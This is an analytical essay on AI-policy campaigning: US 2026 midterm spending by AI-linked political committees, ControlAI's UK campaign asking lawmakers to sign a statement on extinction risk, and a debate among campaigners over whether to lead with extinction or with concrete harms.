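After the primaries, both networks mostly stopped spending directly on candidates. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mainly in safe seats. It thought money worked better in primaries, where it could make a candidate known and influence their approach to AI policy, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

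NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. The individual races are more informative than these win rates, which mostly reflect how each network picked its candidates. A committee that backs candidates in safe seats will have a good record whatever adverts it runs.

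| Race | What the networks did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores came second |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | Public First spent over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won narrowly |
| South Carolina, Senate | Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
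| Montana's 1st District | American Mission spent $590,428 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | American Mission spent over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds; Public First Action also featured him | Donalds won |

Foushee's primary is the best case for saying that Public First's money decided a race. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that she led by just over 1,000 votes and that the money had "likely helped". With a margin that small, almost anything that helped her could have been decisive. But that would be an effect of spending, and it doesn't show whether a message about AI persuaded anyone.

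Public First also helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener to Congress. Both had written state AI legislation, including Wiener's SB 1047 and SB 53. Rutinel made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign, so his victory at least shows that a candidate can run on the subject and win a House seat.

The other side's biggest loss was in South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Republican senator Graham received 46.5 percent of the vote. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned for stronger protections for children online. Carson, who runs the rival network, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you", but many Republicans with no AI money behind them lost on the same night. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

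*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found strategists in both parties who blamed Republican messages about AI. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said that "beat China" had not resonated where it needed to. The Gober advert had used a similar line, and Gober still won a Republican primary in March. Primary voters were more sympathetic to Trump than the November electorate, so the same message could have helped in the primary and failed in November. The interviews suggest this but did not test it.

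Adverts about AI also had to compete with adverts that mentioned Trump. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) counted broadcast adverts for House and Senate races up to June. To measure the effect of its own message, a network would have needed a comparison with similar districts where it did not advertise, and neither network has published one.

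Exit polls provide some evidence that AI mattered. Two thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. In a poll cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. That question combined two subjects, so voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of losing control of AI gave the same answer. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and strategists mentioned data centres more than any other subject. Public First's side of the argument did well, but largely on data centres, while its known adverts had been about children and chips.

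Engagious had put data centres in both the first and last steps of its script. Its other findings seem to have had less influence. In his victory speech, the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that AI risks human extinction. He was using the company heads' warnings, which Engagious had cut from its script because they failed with conservatives, although liberals had found them fairly convincing. Ossoff also used the warnings to accuse the company heads of hypocrisy, a message Engagious does not report testing.

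Candidates who benefited from Leading the Future's adverts did not always agree with its donors afterwards. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that the donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

By September, Leading the Future had softened its own language. The early advert against Bores had defended innovation, but when Zac Moffatt, one of the group's strategists, introduced a new $2 million campaign, he promised policies "that protect workers, families, and communities". Polls or tests may have prompted the change, but the backlash over Bores would have been enough to explain it.

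Soon after the vote, Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that had spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, announced a $1.1 million project to research how to talk to voters about AI. Its chief program officer, Maddie Kriger, expected the answer to be "critical to winning people's votes" (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). She also wanted to be ready for worse AI incidents in the coming year.

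Tomorrow Together's founders see AI as an advantage for Democrats over Trump, so they have reason to look for messages that set the two apart. Public First backs candidates from both parties and needs arguments that Republicans can repeat. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A message that wins Democrats more seats by tying AI to Trump could make those votes harder to get.

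## Why do some campaigners keep messages they are told will fail?

In the autumn of 2024, the British campaign group ControlAI began asking UK lawmakers to sign a short statement that included the word "extinction". García Martínez, who leads the group's work with UK parliamentarians, recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first staffers and MPs to see the text all warned her that nobody would sign anything containing that word. At times she thought they were right, but the group kept it. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, and 125 by 5 May.

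### A statement with "extinction" in it

The statement opens with a report that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies want reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and public services, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a request that the UK keep its promise to pass binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems.

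A lawmaker who signs this says only that eminent people take seriously the risk that AI could kill everyone, which may have made the word easier to accept. The same kind of appeal to authority failed with conservatives in Engagious' July focus groups, when the script cited warnings from company heads. British lawmakers seem to have responded better, perhaps because the people behind the warning included scientists with no AI company to promote. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, writes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that the experts' 2023 statement on extinction is the evidence he shares most.

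ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, but the statement asks only for binding regulation. According to García Martínez, the group argued more directly for a prohibition once lawmakers understood the issue. ControlAI refused to tone down its warnings but started with a smaller demand, and it hasn't said whether anyone's feedback led it to ask for less at first.

When García Martínez gets feedback, she asks whether it came from two, five or twenty people and how much she cares about the idea they are criticising. She will change course on a side issue with limited evidence, but she wants much more evidence before she reconsiders a message at the core of the campaign, because early feedback is scarce and noisy and can dilute a campaign until nothing is left.

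Her point about sample size is a good one, especially as the staffers and MPs were predicting other people's behavior. A lawmaker who privately accepted the word could still have expected colleagues to avoid it. ControlAI's strategy depends on this possibility. The group wants lawmakers to know about the danger and to know that their colleagues know too.

The other half of García Martínez's rule is weaker. Caring about a message is a good reason to keep using it even if it persuades fewer people, but not a reason to doubt that it does. A campaigner could say, "This wording may get us fewer signatures, and we will use it anyway." The rule makes it easy for García Martínez to avoid saying that, because she can always ask for more evidence. The same caution should apply to welcome feedback, including the 125 signatures.

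She also refuses to change the message for different parties. She argues that campaigners who do so will lose both sides' trust once they find out, so campaigners should never make an argument that a listener couldn't repeat elsewhere. She had expected meetings with Conservative and Labour politicians to feel very different, but found that party mattered less than other things, such as a background in computer science or an interest in environmental problems. She chooses explanations and examples to suit each person, but won't give people different accounts of the danger, which Weiss-Blatt feared earlier groups would do.

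ControlAI uses polls to show MPs that their constituents care about the issue. It surveyed the British public with YouGov, and its briefers can tell lawmakers that 79 percent support a UK AI regulator and 87 percent want developers to prove their systems safe before release. But the group isn't known to have used message testing to choose its statement.

### What the signatures show

The staffers said nobody would sign, but 125 people did. They may have meant that the word "extinction" would put many people off, and the signatures can't show whether it did. About 48.5 percent of lawmakers who met ControlAI before backing the campaign went on to sign, according to a May 2026 assessment by lgonza and a co-author. The share might have been higher or lower with a softer opening, but nobody knows because no group of lawmakers saw a version without "extinction".

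ControlAI reaches most lawmakers by cold email, so it could have found out by randomly offering half of them a statement that mentioned "severe risks" instead. But García Martínez's rule is an obstacle here too, because lawmakers talk to each other, and two who compared different versions would have had reason to wonder which one ControlAI meant.

The early signatures are better evidence about the word than the later ones. García Martínez describes the first ten supporters as the hardest to win, because each of them risked standing alone. Support then grew steadily to about 40 or 50, and sped up after that as supporters introduced colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted on the list. The 110th signatory may be following the first 109 and may hardly notice the wording. García Martínez also credits outside events, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which made lawmakers more interested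 in AI generally.

These results are compatible with the Social Change Lab trial, in which extinction came last, because the settings differed. Trial participants read about a harm and answered questions alone. The lawmakers had a meeting of around 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI, and could raise objections and get answers. They had agreed to the meeting, which most people in a survey sample would not do. Refusing a request is also harder in person than on a screen. Alfour calls persuasion "literally the easiest step" and says that ControlAI mostly skips it. That is hard to reconcile with García Martínez's account, in which the group had to refine its explanation repeatedly and handle unexpected objections.

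Signing also takes little effort. One reader of Alfour's post counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters at the time. The rest were members of the House of Lords or of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The reader looked up five of the MPs at random and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. The other four had either said nothing on AI or talked about deepfakes, sexualised images or data centres. The reader also pointed to a parliamentary motion that 33 MPs had signed that February, and thought it suggested that a fair number of MPs dislike AI. The motion is the nearest thing to a comparison with other wording, but it asked for something else, and MPs sign such motions routinely.

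Alfour replied that the post was about experts who had said politicians could not hear about extinction, and that those experts had been wrong. In the post, he had anticipated the objection that a signature isn't a law. He called it fair, but asked readers to consider why it was their first thought. That question is about the critics' motives and doesn't answer their objection.

The strongest sign that some supporters would do more came in March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who backs the campaign, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's input. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report that considered superintelligence as a possible cause. It defines an emergency by damage to infrastructure, national security or human life, which are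 more familiar terms than extinction. MPs had not debated it by early May.

### How other pledge campaigns did

Two ControlAI supporters, lgonza and a co-author, compared the campaign behind the 125 signatures with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest they had found. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose these ties and recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

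Their headline comparison mixes MPs with members of the Lords and the devolved legislatures. Counting MPs alone gives a different picture. (About 46 of the ControlAI signatories were MPs, since the 93 at Westminster were split almost equally between the two houses. The monthly rates are simple divisions.)

| Campaign and year of launch | What MPs did | MPs | Time taken | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
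|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | Signed the AI statement | About 46 | 16 months | About 3 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 3 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | About 12 months | About 7 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, 2005 | Signed a parliamentary motion | 412 | 3.5 years | About 10 | 10–20 |
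| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | Joined a caucus | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | Under 1 | 3–5 |

On this count ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. Torchbearer claims that ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign, but by its own figures Zero Hour had fewer people working on Parliament. Torchbearer counts sixteen months from December 2024. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would make ControlAI's rate a little lower.

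ControlAI started with much less support than the People's Pledge or Zero Hour. The People's Pledge had a wealthy Labour donor as its chair, Boris Johnson's signature within ten days and a public that already wanted a referendum. Zero Hour launched after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and more than 75,000 people had registered as its supporters. When ControlAI began, only one serving legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. ControlAI still matched Zero Hour's pace on an issue that most MPs had never considered, which is impressive and suggests that the word "extinction" was no great obstacle.

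The comparison can't show that the word helped, because it covers eight well-known and fairly successful campaigns and leaves out the ones that failed. None of the eight asked for a statement about AI in milder language. Lobbyists who want a milder approach to AI don't need signatures anyway. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented AI-related meetings with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. As Torchbearer points out, ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

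### The argument from honesty

Alfour's larger complaint is about people who share his fears but always find a respectable reason to work on something other than telling the public and politicians about extinction. He calls this habit "the Spectre". Technical researchers can test models, policy experts can join think tanks that rarely mention extinction to policymakers, and donors can fund either. He says each choice is defensible, but that together they have left politicians hearing about the danger ten years late. He thinks much of the damage was caused by the fear of stepping outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people in politics treat as respectable.

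He also makes a moral claim that doesn't depend on results. In the replies, he wrote that if someone works in AI policy and believes AI could cause extinction, it is dishonest not to make that "abundantly clear".

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, makes a similar argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). By courage he means naming what you think the real problem is, which a person can do politely. Even a true statement can fail this test. If a speaker thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger, it is cowardly, in his sense, to say "we can all agree that it'd be bad if AIs were used" by terrorists to make biological weapons. The same sentence would be fine from somebody who mainly fears terrorists.

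Soares also argues, on practical grounds, that a mild request makes the danger look mild. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares concluded the opposite. Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance were describing AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, so he thought politicians had not understood that the bill was about extinction. He reasoned that people who really expected everybody to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that listeners would find the mismatch "fishy".

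He admits that he and his friend each took the same events as support for what they already believed. His summary also understates the bill, whose liability and shutdown rules went well beyond annual reports. Its supporters had warned openly of catastrophes, though much less of extinction. The narrower SB 53 was signed later in 2025, which supports the friend's view, although a law that requires less should be easier to pass whatever its supporters say about it.

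Soares's evidence for bluntness is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Of seven national security professionals they approached for an endorsement, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies, most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private had agreed to do so in public. Six statements are also very weak evidence of what voters think. ControlAI's signatures support his view better because they are public and came from politicians, but those politicians were in the UK and he was writing mostly about Washington.

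Several researchers agreed with only part of Soares's essay. One replied that people should speak confidently about whatever they do believe, which might be only that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another warned that speakers look like ideologues if they treat a belief as obvious when the listener finds it strange. Neither objection is a reason to talk about something else.

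The honesty camp's third worry is that a softened campaign will win the wrong law. Leicht makes the best case for this in *Press Play To Continue*, although he has no sympathy for a pause. He was responding to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres. The coalition behind such proposals includes people who worry about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and nearly all of those groups are bigger than the one that fears catastrophe. Leicht expects the catastrophe group to lose when the details are negotiated. Congress might, for example, restrict the release of AI models but let companies build any model internally. He also expects moderate politicians to adopt the talk about jobs and drop the talk about extinction, because voters care more about jobs.

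The November 2026 results fit Leicht's prediction so far. Voters rejected data centres in nearly all the local measures, but those votes don't require any company to test a model. Still, he doesn't conclude that campaigners should talk more about extinction. He would start with transparency and whistleblower protection, add independent audits, and regulate further once the audits show what is wrong. A campaigner who thinks superintelligence is a few years away would probably find that too slow.

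### The case for starting somewhere else

The opposite advice is older than any of the AI message tests. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, compared AI campaigners with people who oppose new housing. These opponents usually ask for homes that are affordable, suit the neighbourhood and spare wildlife, rather than saying they are against houses, and few politicians want to argue with that. If the conditions prevent building, the developers get the blame. Clare thought AI campaigners could learn from this, and preferred a rule barring companies from releasing a surprising new model unless they can prove it is safe.

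A researcher from Rethink Priorities replied with survey results that partly supported Clare. In the organisation's April 2023 survey, 70 percent thought the government should regulate AI in the way it regulates medicines, while 51 percent supported a pause. The pause question offered a neutral answer and the regulation question apparently didn't, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Among people who took a side, 77 percent favoured regulation and 67 percent a pause.

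Other replies disputed the comparison with housing. One reader noted that the movements against genetically modified crops and nuclear power had opposed those technologies by name and often succeeded. Another cited Extinction Rebellion, whose demand for net-zero emissions in Britain by 2025 may have made the official target of 2050 look moderate. Leicht doubts that this effect would help AI campaigners, because it depends on moderates wanting a milder version of the same thing. Democrats such as Senator John Fetterman attacked the data-centre moratorium outright.

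Another objection was that Clare's rule might amount to a pause. If nobody can yet prove that a powerful model is safe, a company required to prove safety before release can't release one. Clare could accept that because the rule matched his stated aim of safe progress. For a campaigner who wants no superintelligence under any conditions, the same rule would be closer to a pretext, like the housing protester's concern for birds.

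The founder's essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a fuller theory of why concrete harms should come first. Drawing on the Seismic paper, it gives three reasons why extinction leaves people passive: they push away thoughts of death, they find it hard to imagine accelerating change, and a story in which everybody dies has no one to rescue. The founder also thinks that lobbyists win when an issue is technical and few people are watching, and that politicians start to fear voters only when the issue reaches town halls and elections, which the founder believes extinction never will.

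The founder compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a Pennsylvania petition that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Marching takes more effort than signing, though, and residents can win a local planning dispute. ControlAI's results are better evidence in favour of the extinction message. Andrea (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in the UK and the US contacted their lawmakers about superintelligence through the group's website, so some of the public will clearly act on that message. But ControlAI had also paid for adverts and worked with video creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them, so 30,000 could still be a small share of those who heard it. Torchbearer estimates that emails from constituents directly produced only 5 to 10 of the parliamentary signatures.

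### Facts and ethics

The founder admires ControlAI and calls its work with parliamentarians critical. The essay's advice is about building public pressure, so much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference in audience. Politicians who will sit through a briefing may respond to warnings about extinction, while voters who see a 30-second advert may respond to messages about their children or their electricity bill.

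Campaigners still disagree about what moves a legislature. Alfour thinks that most politicians have simply not heard about superintelligence and will care once somebody tells them. One of his readers replied that information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but a law that costs companies a great deal of money will need lawmakers who share the underlying worldview. The founder would add that it also needs voters who will punish lawmakers for giving way. A binding vote in Parliament would test these views much better than another hundred signatures. Campaigners also dispute whether laws on chatbots or jobs can later restrain more dangerous systems, and so far nobody has shown that they do.

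People who agreed on all those facts would still disagree about persuasion. Alfour thinks that leaving out your main reason is dishonest even if it works. The critic who counted his MPs agreed that campaigns about "current issues" often turn into dishonest scaremongering, but saw nothing wrong with spending a career on better safety tests. Ng has a similar complaint to Alfour's about groups that promote whatever sways the public, but also thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced.

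ControlAI has faced this complaint. Before it settled on superintelligence, it ran a campaign against deepfakes. In the replies to Alfour's post, another reader called that campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied this and defended the campaign by citing the harm that deepfakes do, including fraud and sexual images of people who never consented. Someone can sincerely oppose deepfakes and fear extinction more, but the exchange shows that outsiders struggle to tell when that is the case. García Martínez gives this difficulty as the practical reason for having one message.

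Soares would accept a compromise in which a campaigner tells a senator what worries them most, offers to explain it in detail, and meanwhile works with the senator where their interests overlap. Under that rule, a group that fears superintelligence could back a child-safety bill as long as it didn't conceal the fear. The founder's plan is close to this. It would start with parents' worries about chatbots, then explain why nobody can yet make such systems reliably safe.

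Short adverts are a harder case because no later conversation follows. The Future of Life Institute's advert "Hands" left out the risk to the whole human race that Aguirre raised with reporters. Viewers could learn about the institute's fears by looking it up, but most of those in Iowa or Maine presumably didn't. Message tests can't settle whether the institute had a duty to tell them in the advert itself.
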